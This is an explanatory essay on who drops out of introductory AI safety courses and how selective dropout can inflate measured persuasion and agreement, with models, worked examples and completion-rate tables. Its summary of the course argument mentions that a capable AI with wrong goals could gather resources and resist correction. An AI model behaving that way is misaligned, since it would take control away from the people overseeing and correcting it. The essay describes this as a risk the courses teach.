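# Dropout from introductory AI safety courses and its effect on the beliefs of those who remain

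## The courses and the question about who leaves

An introductory AI safety course is a short, usually free programme in which newcomers read about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and discuss the readings in a small group. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. Thousands of people have joined such courses since 2021, but many who are admitted do not finish.

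Organisers mostly learn how a course affected people's beliefs by asking the people who finished it. If participants who found the arguments unconvincing left more often than the rest, surveys of alumni would make the courses look more persuasive than they are, and the community that recruits from the courses would seem to agree more than the people who first signed up. This would matter little if people left for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as exams, a new job or an awkward time zone. No provider appears to have published a measurement of what people who left believe, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

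### How a course works

Each week, participants get a set of readings, then meet the same handful of people for an hour or two of discussion led by a facilitator with more background in the field. *AGI Strategy*, the introductory course from BlueDot Impact, the largest provider, takes 25 hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) Each of its five units consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight other participants. People can take the course over five weeks or five days, and they receive a certificate if they complete it.

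The entering cohort is everyone the organisers admit to one run of a course, whether or not they ever attend. Organisers often also call the five to ten people who meet each week a "cohort", but "discussion group" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the whole intake.

University groups tend to require less work. The student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs an eight-week fellowship, which MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes as meeting in sections of about ten, with two facilitators, dinner, and no work outside the meetings. A student with doubts can stay in the fellowship by giving up one evening a week, whereas a BlueDot participant has to find another three hours to prepare for a subject they may be losing interest in.

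Many courses also include a project, such as a short piece of research or a policy memo. Two European courses that use the free textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, run for eight weeks, followed by an optional four-week project phase. BlueDot Impact offers its technical project as a separate 30-hour course for people who can already code.

### The argument that participants meet

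The case runs roughly as follows. Companies are building AI systems that grow more capable every year, and systems that outperform people at most work may arrive soon. Developers train these systems by rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest, rather than writing their goals by hand, and this can leave a system with goals that nobody intended. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. People could also use powerful AI to make biological weapons, attack infrastructure or seize political power. Any of these could cause a catastrophe, perhaps one from which humanity would not recover. Researchers and governments can make such a catastrophe less likely if they act early, and so few people work on the problem that one more can make a difference.

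The courses differ in emphasis. The syllabus in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) moves from the pace of AI progress to failures of outer alignment, in which developers may reward the wrong thing, and of inner alignment, in which a system may learn a goal other than the one they rewarded. BlueDot Impact gives more room to what people and institutions might do with AI. The course outline in its *Racing to a Better Future* has a unit on pathways to harm, with options on concentrated power, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* makes the case more mildly, explaining why many experts worry that further advances could bring severe risks to society as a whole.

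The MIT and BlueDot outlines both present the reasons for worry first and the remedies afterwards. Someone who finishes BlueDot's third unit unpersuaded has two units left, one on defences against the dangers and one on choosing a way to contribute. This is an obvious moment for a doubter to stop, but it is only a reason to suspect that doubters leave, since some enjoy an argument and will stay for it.

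### From a Cambridge reading group to monthly courses

The format began as a fix for poor attendance. In 2020, people interested in AI safety in Cambridge, England, were meeting to discuss papers and blog posts. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back, while experienced members repeatedly explained the same basics. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, offered to write a structured curriculum. Between January and March 2021, he and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, tested it with ten organisers of local groups, each taking five. That summer the Cambridge organisers ran a revised version online for 168 participants and 28 facilitators, which became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Participants met for seven weeks. Roughly the first half of the readings covered the reasons for concern and the second half covered proposed technical solutions,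 with a final week on governance.

The newcomers who gave up on the original reading group seem to have left because they found it too difficult, whether or not they agreed with its ideas. Dropout from the courses could have equally ordinary causes.

The team that ran the early rounds went on to found BlueDot Impact to work on courses full time. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. The organisation reports 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026, and says it has run courses monthly since 2025. Elsewhere it puts the total at 12,000. These totals include courses on AI governance and biosecurity, and because BlueDot does not define "trained", they may also include people who started a course and left. They give a fair idea of how many people the courses reach, but not of how many finish.

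The other providers are smaller:

- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a free online course of 12 weeks at five hours a week, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* gives 240 participants for the autumn 2024 session. The course follows a textbook by the center's director, Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which also exists as a shorter self-paced course on Coursera.
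- Student groups run their own versions, often adapted from Ngo's curriculum, and Kairos, an organisation that funds these groups and finds mentors for their organisers, has gone from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.
- The AI Safety Collab is a joint effort of local groups, mainly in Europe, with unpaid facilitators. In ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, the network that coordinates it offered an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, with the local groups finding participants and the network handling applications and scheduling.

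### Where the courses lose people

People can drop out at five points between hearing of a course and answering its final survey. The organisers know more about those who drop out later.

**Not applying.** Nobody can count the people who hear of a course but don't apply. They probably include most of those who think the subject is overblown. BlueDot Impact addresses its course page to readers who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan and who want to do something about it. The pool of applicants also changes with the news. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a recent round of its research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said recent AI incidents had caught their interest. A finding about people who entered a course in 2021 may therefore not hold for those who entered in 2026.

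BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* reports that the organisation rejects more than half of applications. It looks for people who are already applying for roles, building things, writing or talking to others in the field, and it suggests that applicants ask themselves whether they will act on the course within six months. It sends people who have not yet thought seriously about the risks to a short self-paced course first. These criteria don't test belief, but a person who doubts that there is a problem will find it hard to promise to act on it within six months.

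Other providers also admit far fewer people than apply. When student groups at Harvard and MIT ran a joint introductory programme in autumn 2022, more than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a newer course on how to make the long-term future go well, report 2,361 applicants and over 1,000 participants across 11 earlier runs of AI safety courses. Some of the gap will be applicants who changed their minds before the organisers decided on their applications.

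A **no-show** is someone who registers for a place or gets one but never attends a session. No-shows provide different evidence about dropout than people who quit halfway, because they may have skimmed the first readings at most and cannot have left over anything that happened in the discussion group.

Dropout, which some writers call attrition, means leaving a course after admission and before its end. This includes no-shows, though the interesting cases are people who attended for a while and then stopped. Completion means meeting a course's own standard for finishing, which varies between courses. Under CeSIA's rules for courses using its textbook, a participant earns a certificate by attending at least 80 percent of sessions, doing the reading, taking part in discussion and handing in a project or something equivalent. Someone could therefore attend every session, skip the project and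 count as a non-completer without having dropped out. ENAIS gives a completion rate of 54 percent for recent runs of the AI Safety Collab, but this means little unless the reader knows which standard ENAIS used.

Non-response means not filling in a survey, and it can happen at the end of a course even among people who completed everything else. They may skip the final survey because they stayed out of politeness, were unimpressed and see little point in giving feedback, or because they loved the course but were busy.

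Belief could play a part at any of these points. Unconvinced people are those who are not persuaded that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, whether they are undecided or firmly sceptical. Dropout is belief-dependent when a person's chance of leaving varies with their beliefs or with how they respond to the arguments. Selection before the course also limits the effect of belief-dependent dropout. If hardly any unconvinced people apply and get in, even a strong tendency among them to leave would barely change the make-up of the group that finishes.

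### Two claims that need separate tests

The first claim is that surveys of alumni overstate conversion, meaning the share of people whom a course moves from unconvinced to convinced, because they leave out people who dropped out. Such a survey can be accurate about those who finished and still mislead a reader who applies its result to everyone admitted. Career figures raise a similar concern. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 percent of its graduates land what it calls impactful roles within six months of completing a course, and that calculation excludes people who left before the end.

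The second claim is that alumni are more alike in their beliefs than the entrants were. Testing it takes some care because two different effects can produce this pattern. Suppose some members of a discussion group worry about AI and others think the worry is exaggerated. If the doubters stop coming after the third week, a poll at the end will find more concern on average than one at the start, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average belief caused by some members leaving. If everybody stays and the doubters become worried, the final poll might look the same, but the change is a persuasion effect, a change in individuals' beliefs caused by the course. Real courses could easily produce both effects at once.

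Organisers can remove the composition effect from a before-and-after comparison by asking the same people the same questions at the start and end of the course, rather than polling whoever is present each time. This does not show how people who left responded to the arguments. If they were harder to persuade than those who finished, the result will still overstate how persuasive the course was for everyone who started it.

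Either claim can hold without the other. If people left only because of their timetables and the course persuaded nearly everyone who stayed, alumni would be more alike than entrants, but the alumni survey would be about right. Or the people who left might be those who arrived fully convinced and found nothing new in the readings. The course could not have converted them, so a survey of finishers would overstate the share of entrants it converted, even though no doubters had left. A composition effect can even lower average concern if the most worried participants quit, perhaps to take a job in the field.

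Who finishes the courses also affects the groups that recruit from them. MIT AI Alignment expects applicants for membership to have finished the introductory fellowship or to have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. Members get office space, weekly research discussions and meetings with visiting researchers. Some also help run the group's programmes. If unconvinced students leave the fellowship early, few of them will join those discussions or help choose what the next intake reads.

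## How dropout could produce agreement without persuasion

The economist Philip Trammell worked out how departures alone could produce a group of believers who feel surer than they should. The pseudonymous writer Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the core of Trammell's blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, in a post of the same name on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Trammell offers a thought experiment without data, so it can show that departures could have this effect, but not that they do in any actual course.

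### Trammell's argument

In Trammell's model, people hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the most valuable use of charitable money and talent, or that Sikhism is true. They then listen to a first round of arguments. Each listener judges the round's strength with a random error that averages zero across listeners. Those who find it too weak stop there. The others explain their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply, and decide again whether to continue.

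Listeners' errors in judging a round cancel out among everyone who hears it, but not among those who stay for the next. Suppose a round has a true strength of 4 on a ten-point scale, people stay if they rate it 5 or higher, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. About 31 percent stay, and they rate the round 6.3 on average. Their average is too high because only people who overrated the round by at least a point stayed, even though no individual listener leans towards belief.

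After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, because the deeper arguments reached only those whom the earlier ones had won over. An outsider might take their agreement as a sign that the claim is true, since they are the best-informed people. Trammell argues that most randomly chosen people would not accept the claim if they had to hear the whole case.

He finds the effect more worrying when the case is a long chain of loosely argued steps, each fairly plausible by itself. Suppose 1,000 people start on a case with five steps, and each step convinces 70 percent of the people who hear it.

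| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave | Share of hearers who go on to accept the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 17% |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 24% |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 34% |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 49% |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 70% |

Only 168 people, or 17 percent, reach the end, and all of them are believers. The other 832 rejected the case at different steps, so no single objection has majority support. At the third step, for example, 147 people gave up and 343 accepted the step. A believer who meets any one of these sceptics can truthfully reply that most people who considered that objection disagreed with it.

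The table treats all listeners as equally easy to persuade. If half of them accept any given step 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, the first step still convinces 70 percent of its hearers, but 31 percent of the starters now reach the end. Of those, 95 percent come from the easily persuaded half. The fifth step convinces 87 percent of the people who hear it, although it is no stronger than the first. The case would therefore seem to get better to anyone who sat through all five steps.

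A course filters people less strictly than this, because participants can attend week three without accepting week two, and they may stay for the company, the certificate or the pleasure of arguing. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, questioned whether people hear arguments in order and stop at the first one that annoys them. Steiner suggested that they might instead engage with all of the arguments to different degrees and get fed up with the whole subject. Steiner didn't think this made much difference, and it may not change the final level of agreement. But it matters to an organiser looking for the reading that drives doubters away, because there may be no such reading. It also somewhat weakens part of Trammell's argument, because a person who has tired of the whole subject has no single objection for a believer to rebut.

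### How much the mix of beliefs can shift

The size of a composition effect depends on two numbers. One is the share of entrants who are concerned about catastrophic risk from AI when they arrive. The other is relative retention, the share of concerned entrants who finish divided by the share of unconvinced entrants who finish. With odds defined as the number of concerned people divided by the number of unconvinced people, and nobody changing their mind, the rule is:

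odds of concern among finishers = odds of concern at entry × relative retention

Suppose 100 people enter a course, 40 of them concerned and 60 unconvinced. If 80 percent of the concerned and 40 percent of the unconvinced finish, relative retention is 2. The finishers are 32 concerned people and 24 unconvinced ones, so the concerned share rises from 40 percent to 57 percent. The odds that a participant is concerned double, from 40:60 to 32:24.

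The same doubling of the odds can move the concerned share a lot or a little, depending on where it starts:

| Concerned at entry | Among finishers, relative retention 1.25 | Relative retention 2 | Relative retention 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| 40% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| 70% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% |

The bottom row shows that dropout can raise agreement only slightly if selection has already kept most doubters out. Dropout can have the largest effect in a course that admits people with a range of views, such as an open university fellowship.

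The overall completion rate doesn't show whether concerned people were more likely to finish than unconvinced people. In the example, 56 of the 100 entrants finish. The organisers would record the same 56 percent if both groups had finished at the same rate, and dropout would then not have changed the mix of beliefs.

### When dropout makes a group more alike

A group's average concern can rise without the group becoming more uniform. One measure of uniformity is the chance that two people picked at random disagree about whether AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. That chance is 48 percent among the 100 entrants above and 49 percent among the 56 finishers. The group began with a majority of doubters and lost enough of them to end up close to an even split, where disagreement is most likely.

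If 70 of the 100 entrants are concerned and the finishing rates stay the same, the concerned share rises to 82 percent, and the chance that two people disagree falls from 42 percent to 29 percent. When the concerned start as a majority, any higher dropout rate among doubters makes the group more alike. A concerned minority has to become a large enough majority for this to happen. If 40 percent of entrants are concerned, their share has to rise above 60 percent, which requires them to be more than 2.25 times as likely to finish as doubters.

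Psychologists have looked for this kind of narrowing in workplaces. Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that people seek out organisations that suit them, employers pick applicants who fit, and those who fit badly leave, so the staff become more alike over time. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) tested the idea on 87 managers at a chain of bookshops who had taken a personality questionnaire. Managers with longer service varied less than newer ones on three of its four scales and more on the fourth, extraversion, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a comparison of 15 sales districts, those with longer-serving managers were significantly more uniform on the scale measuring whether people like to settle matters or keep their options open, and significantly more varied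 on extraversion.

The sample was small, and it included only current staff, so the study could not separate the effect of who left from the effect of who joined. Denton's explanation for the odd result is still useful. Extraversion may have little to do with running a bookshop well, so managers who differed from their colleagues on it had no reason to leave. Likewise, dropout from a course might narrow opinion on whether AI is dangerous, a question that comes up every week, while finishers still disagree about how soon the danger will arrive or what governments should do.

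### Two ways to overestimate a course's effect

So far nobody has changed their mind. Real courses presumably do persuade some people, and dropout can then distort the results in two ways.

Suppose 100 people enter, 40 concerned and 60 unconvinced, and by the halfway point the course has persuaded 20 of the 60. After that, people stay or leave according to their current beliefs, and 80 percent of the concerned and 40 percent of the unconvinced finish. The 64 finishers are 32 people who were concerned from the start, 16 converts and 16 who are still unconvinced.

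If everyone had answered a survey on their last day of attendance, concern would have risen from 40 percent to 60 percent, a gain of 20 points. An organiser who polls all entrants at the start but only the finishers at the end will find a gain of 35 points, from 40 percent to 75 percent. Part of the difference is a composition effect, because half of the finishers were already concerned when they arrived, compared with 40 percent of all entrants.

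Comparing finishers with their own earlier answers removes that part, but the gain, from 50 percent to 75 percent, is still 5 points too large. Half of the finishers who arrived unconvinced changed their minds, but only a third of all unconvinced entrants did. Asking finishers whether the course changed their mind also overstates its effect, even if they all remember correctly and answer honestly.

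A survey of finishers can exaggerate how persuasive a course was even if finishers and leavers arrived with identical beliefs. This would happen if the leavers were the people whom the readings failed to persuade, and application forms would not reveal it. Evidence that the two groups started out alike therefore does not show that they responded alike to the course. Organisers with no answers from leavers can still calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values a result could take depending on what the missing people would have answered.

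To separate these effects properly, researchers have to follow people after they leave. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) did this for German workers, using a survey that tracked the same people between 2005 and 2017, with separate analyses of those who joined an occupation, left it or stayed in it. People with similar personalities tended to join similar occupations, those who least resembled others in their occupation were more likely to leave, and those who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. All three patterns appeared in each period studied. Careers last far longer than an eight-week course and personality isn't belief, so the size of these effects is no guide to their size in a course. But selection, dropout and real change can all contribute to the same uniformity, so an organiser who finds one has not ruled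 out the others.

### How departures can change the minds of those who stay

The arithmetic above assumes that people make up their minds separately. But when two doubters drop out of a discussion group of eight, the other six hear fewer doubts.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described something similar long before the courses existed. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, asked why some cults seem to grow more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given up their homes and savings can't bear to admit a mistake, so each of them believes harder. Yudkowsky suggested that the more sceptical members might leave first. The name comes from physics: when the fastest atoms escape from a trap, the average energy of those left behind falls, though no remaining atom needs to have slowed down. (In the human case the ones who escape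 are the cooler heads.)

Yudkowsky added that once the moderates have gone, the undecided hear arguments from only one side, and the remaining members encourage one another. A composition effect can then turn into a persuasion effect. On one mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a small faction insulted the libertarians until most of them left and most of the others stopped posting, after which the list moved well to the left. When an outspoken critic leaves, the milder doubts of the next most sceptical person also start to look extreme. That person may then leave too, so relative retention could rise as a course goes on.

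These are anecdotes, and the evidence for the puzzle about cults may be weaker than Yudkowsky assumed. A reader's comment under the essay quotes a 2011 article by Vaughan Bell, who reported that later studies of failed prophecies found no group that reacted with a burst of recruiting, and that most groups adjusted their beliefs only slightly. The mechanism is still easy to imagine in a discussion group, but a facilitator can weaken it by presenting the arguments of the doubters who left. That is harder to do on a mailing list where everyone is angry.

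### Who is more likely to be wrong

Dropout can increase the proportion of people who agree with a true belief as well as a false one, so Trammell's example is not by itself a reason to side with the people who left. A university course on evolution probably ends with a higher proportion of people who accept evolution than it started with, partly because creationists drop it, and this is no reason to doubt evolution.

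The symmetry is clearer if a round's true strength on the earlier ten-point scale rises from 4 to 6 and nothing else changes. Then 69 percent of listeners stay, and they overrate the round by 1 point on average. The 31 percent who leave underrate it by 2.3 points. So when the argument is good, those who leave make the larger errors.

Whether the case is strong or weak, the people who remain agree with one another, so their agreement is poor evidence about how good the arguments were. The share who remain is more informative. Over five rounds, 16 percent of listeners would finish the stronger case and only 0.3 percent the weaker one. But a low completion rate is evidence of a weak case only if people leave because of the arguments, rather than for reasons such as exams.

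People who drop out also have fewer chances to discover a mistake. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the hot stove effect, in which a bad first impression of something discourages the further experience that might correct that impression. In one example, learners sample something whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. They try it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they did not. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59 percent of them are below zero.

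The bias arises because a good start tends to be followed by more tries, so later results dilute it more than they dilute a bad start. Suppose the true average is zero. If the first two tries average +1, ten more will on average bring the figure down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more try will on average raise it only to −2/3. Denrell shows that the bias affects even ideal reasoners, who allow for how little they have seen, but in a weaker sense: their beliefs are right on average, yet more than half of these reasoners end up too pessimistic.

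Someone who dislikes the first week's readings and stops reading is in much the same position as the learner with a bad start. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me (2005)* applies this reasoning to first impressions of other people. We tend to avoid people we dislike, so bad impressions last longer than good ones unless circumstances keep bringing us together. By the same logic, a student with friends in the fellowship will keep hearing about AI after a poor first session and may revise their opinion, while an online participant in another time zone can drop the subject entirely.

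Trammell and Denrell differ on what happens to people who stay. In Denrell's model, their early enthusiasm fades because each new experience bears on the same question, so the errors average out. In Trammell's model, it lasts because every round brings a new argument and nobody returns to the old ones. A course is closer to Denrell's model if its later weeks test the earlier claims again, and closer to Trammell's if they don't. If the second half of a syllabus covers remedies, a participant who was convinced too easily in week two may have few chances to notice this by week six.

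### The counterarguments nobody develops

Dropout may also affect which arguments exist. Someone who decides after an hour or two that AI poses no great danger will usually move on rather than spend years refining the case for that view. People who become worried may make a career of the subject and get good at answering objections. A newcomer who compares the two sides will then find careful arguments for concern and hasty ones against it, whichever side is right. Christian apologists, Marxists, and biologists who debate creationists can often answer all the common objections to their views too.

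A weak opening could make this worse. The forum member 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, points out that a movement with one especially unconvincing stage will meet fewer objections at later stages, because the likely critics have already left. In the five-step example, 72 people reach the last step and reject it. If the first step convinced only 30 percent of its hearers, that number would fall to 31, even though the fifth step would be no more convincing. A course that opens with its least persuasive readings could therefore reduce criticism of the rest of its syllabus, even if nobody planned it.

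Raemon, another forum member, replied to Noosphere89 that the quality of the critics' engagement is evidence. Raemon was at first wary of the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and clever people can make complicated arguments for false conclusions. Over about four years of reading critics' replies, Raemon came to think the critics had not understood or addressed the main points. Raemon thought some later critics did better and offered useful ways to rethink what to do about AI, but that none gave a good reason to think the risk was small.

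Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies from critics should count as some evidence for a claim, but argued that the selection is so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence. That seems partly right. If the best potential critics lose interest early, the remaining criticism will tend to be poor even when the claim is false. But even a casual critic could find an obvious flaw, so years of weak objections do rule out the simplest mistakes. Noosphere89 also raised the harder problem that if a few people in a field are far more able than the rest, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a small group with extreme views is right for reasons most people can't follow or has fooled itself through selection.

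A more optimistic reply is that nobody has to judge a view by how many people defend it. People have argued about AI risk for decades, and many machine-learning researchers would be glad to show that their work is safe. A participant who wants the opposing case can look it up, so selective dropout creates little more than some extra searching for them. But they can't look up the arguments that a doubter would have reached only after another year of thought. That is one reason to pay sceptics to keep engaging, as some experiments outside the courses have done.

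### When the convinced leave first

All of this assumes that doubters leave first, but the most worried participants may leave before them, out of boredom or to take a job in the field. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalls that the researcher Anders Sandberg used the cooling metaphor in the 1990s to say that modern Swedes are so nice because the fiercest Vikings had left.

Relative retention is then below 1, and dropout lowers the concerned share of the group. If 40 of 100 entrants are concerned, and 40 percent of the concerned and 80 percent of the unconvinced finish, the concerned make up 16 of the 64 finishers, or 25 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. This can hide a course's success. If 12 of the 48 unconvinced finishers become concerned by the last week, the concerned make up 28 of the 64, or 44 percent. An organiser with only the opening and closing polls would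 see a rise of 4 points and conclude that the course had persuaded hardly anyone, when it had persuaded a quarter of the unconvinced who stayed.

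## Attendance and completion records

No provider appears to have published separate completion rates for concerned and unconvinced entrants, which are needed to work out relative retention. Organisers do publish how many people attended and how many finished, usually in a review written to help plan the next round. These counts set an upper limit on how many doubters can have left. A few organisers also give attendance by week, which helps to show whether people leave while they are reading about the dangers of AI or afterwards.

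Published rates range from 17 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that variation arises because organisers define finishing differently and calculate the rate from different starting groups.

### Course by course

The online round of AGI Safety Fundamentals in summer 2021 admitted 168 people. About 120 of them, or 71 percent, attended at least three-quarters of the seven discussions, which meant missing no more than one. The attendance figure excludes the optional project at the end.

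BlueDot Impact's later alignment courses had a learning phase, with weekly readings and discussions, and then a project phase. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 74 percent of participants in the March 2024 round attended the last learning session and 36 percent submitted a project. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports 67 percent and 50 percent for the next round. It also gives the March attendance figure as 71 percent, without explaining the difference.

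None of these figures is the share of participants who earned BlueDot's certificate. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants in the March round could earn one either by attending almost all the learning sessions or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality.

The student groups at Harvard and MIT enrolled about 130 people in 13 introductory discussion groups in autumn 2022. About 60 of them (46 percent, by a loose standard) were still attending when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* near the end of the term. In two AI governance groups run by the same organisers, 14 of the 15 people who started were still attending. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this wide, but people who choose a specialised policy group may be more committed from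 the start.

AIS Collab Germany, which runs discussion groups online and in person, gives the clearest count of people who never turned up. In winter 2023, 118 people applied, 63 attended at least one session and 30 completed the course. In summer 2024, the organisers accepted 82 of 83 applicants, of whom 60 attended at least one session and 38 completed the course.

The Center for AI Safety ran Machine Learning Safety Scholars in summer 2022 and asked the students, mostly undergraduates, to spend 30 to 40 hours a week studying machine learning and then the safety problems it raises. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, counts 63 graduates and 41 dropouts, a completion rate of 61 percent. Students could graduate without doing the final project, and the organisers eventually let them skip two assignments.

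The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught practical safety research skills in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays in 2025. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 of those 21 finished, which meant attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. TARA is more advanced than an introductory course, and people who give up 14 Saturdays for it have probably already decided that the subject matters.

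Figures for the newest introductory courses are scarce. Neither BlueDot Impact nor the organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship* say how many people finished, and ENAIS does not say how many participants its 54 percent completion rate is based on. BlueDot's detailed records therefore describe courses longer than the one it now offers to beginners.

| Course | Counted from | Standard | Share who met it |
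|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | 168 admitted | Attended at least 75% of discussions | 71% (about 120) |
| ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022 | 104 graduates and dropouts | Graduated; final project optional | 61% (63) |
| Harvard and MIT introductory groups, autumn 2022 | About 130 enrolled | Still attending late in the term | 46% (about 60) |
| Harvard and MIT governance groups, autumn 2022 | 15 starters | Still attending late in the term | 93% (14) |
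| BlueDot alignment course, March 2023 | Participants (number not given) | Attended last learning session | 44% (estimate) |
| | | Submitted a project | 17% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 63 who attended at least once | Completed; standard not defined | 48% (30) |
| | 118 applicants | Completed; standard not defined | 25% (30) |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Participants (number not given) | Attended last learning session | 71% or 74% |
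| | | Submitted a project | 36% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 60 who attended at least once | Completed; standard not defined | 63% (38) |
| | 82 accepted | Completed; standard not defined | 46% (38) |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Participants (number not given) | Attended last learning session | 67% |
| | | Submitted a project | 50% |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 selected | Attended 10 of 14 sessions and did a project | 90% (19) |
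| AI Safety Collab, recent rounds as of December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 54% |

### How the denominator changes the rate

Of the people who applied to the German winter course, 25 percent completed it. Among those who came at least once, the completion rate was 48 percent, which is the better measure of how well the course retained people who tried it. The 25 percent figure is more useful for estimating how many sign-ups an organiser needs for each finisher.

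The people who were admitted but never attended a session matter most for the question about belief. Of the 88 applicants who did not complete the course, 55 never attended, so at most 33 left after seeing what the course was like. In the summer round, 22 of the 44 non-completers never attended. Organisers could raise the completion rate among everyone admitted as much by getting people to the first session as by keeping those who came.

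(The German count of no-shows is probably a little too high. It is simply the 118 applicants minus the 63 who came, although the organisers confirmed only "95%+" of the applicants, so it may include a few people who never had a place.)

Weekly attendance in the same course started at about 90 percent. The organisers must have calculated this from the 63 people who ever attended, because 90 percent of the 118 applicants would be more than 63. By week eight attendance was about 40 percent, or roughly 25 people, which is fewer than the 30 who completed the course. The gap was wider in the summer round, when about 29 people came in the last week and 38 completed, so at least nine people completed the course without attending that week.

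AIS Collab Germany does not define a "successful" completion, but completion cannot have required a project, since participants submitted fewer than five projects in the winter and two in the summer. CeSIA's certificate rules, which now cover the AI Safety Collab, require 80 percent attendance and a project or equivalent. The German completion rates might have been far lower under those rules, even with the same people attending.

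The same percentage rule can be stricter in a shorter course. An 80 percent rule allows one absence over eight sessions but none over four. TARA's ten sessions out of 14 come to 71 percent, below the 75 percent that the organisers of the 2021 course used.

Definitions can also change between rounds. In spring 2025 the Collab had 372 applicants, accepted 312 and placed 236 in discussion groups. AIS Collab Germany calls these 236 "active participants" and presents their share of those accepted, 76 percent, as an improvement on 73 percent the previous summer. But in earlier rounds an active participant was someone who had attended at least one session. Some of the 236 presumably never attended one, so attendance may have fallen. The entries for weekly attendance and completion for spring 2025 are blank.

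The same problem affects the 54 percent completion rate that ENAIS advertises. The two German rounds together had a completion rate of 55 percent among people who attended at least once and 34 percent among all applicants. ENAIS's recent rounds did about as well as those two if it counted from attenders, and much better if it counted from everyone admitted.

Comparisons between providers are harder still, because selective providers lose some people before the count begins. BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of its applicants, whereas the German organisers accepted nearly everyone. BlueDot also asked accepted applicants in the March 2024 round to confirm their place by submitting their availability. Jones reports that 93 percent of those who confirmed attended their first meeting. In the German winter course, only 53 percent of applicants ever attended. Some people who would have been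 no-shows in Germany probably never confirmed their place at BlueDot, because they didn't bother to submit their availability.

### When people leave

BlueDot's March 2024 course provides the best data on when attendance declined. After the first meeting, attendance fell to 75 percent by session 6 and 74 percent by session 7, the last of the learning phase. It dropped to 54 percent at session 8, when the projects began, and 39 percent at the final project session.

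The largest recorded one-week fall in attendance came after participants had read the case for concern and most of the proposed remedies. Jones lists several problems to fix for the next round, including late guidance, a lack of sample projects and vague information about the time involved. The organisers had also moved participants into new groups for the projects, which separated them from people they had got to know, and some lost their usual meeting time. One facilitator complained that the project groups were much less engaged and lost far more people.

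A drop of 20 points in one week, after a drop of one point the week before, is unlikely to come from sudden doubt about AI risk. Belief could still have influenced who left then. Someone who has enjoyed the discussions but suspects that the danger is exaggerated may see the start of a 20-hour project as a polite time to stop. The participants who carried on would then be more concerned on average, even if most of those who left did so because of the workload or the new groups.

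Attendance fell more steadily in the German courses. In the winter round it went from about 90 percent to about 40 percent over eight weeks. In the summer round it went from about 78 percent to 38 percent by weeks six and seven, then rose to about 48 percent at the end, so at least some of the people absent in those weeks had not dropped out.

Attendance is an even poorer measure of involvement during projects. At BlueDot, several participants met their facilitator one to one instead of joining the group, and others skipped sessions to get on with their work. The 39 percent attendance at the final project session is therefore a low estimate of how many people were still involved.

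Some participants did not choose to leave. In the March round BlueDot introduced software that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, and a bug made it remove some people by mistake. Jones found no clear sign that removals improved attendance. Very few of the people removed for real absences got in touch afterwards, which suggests that most had already lost interest or run out of time. At ML Safety Scholars, eight of the 41 dropouts had plagiarised, and the organisers expelled at least some of them.

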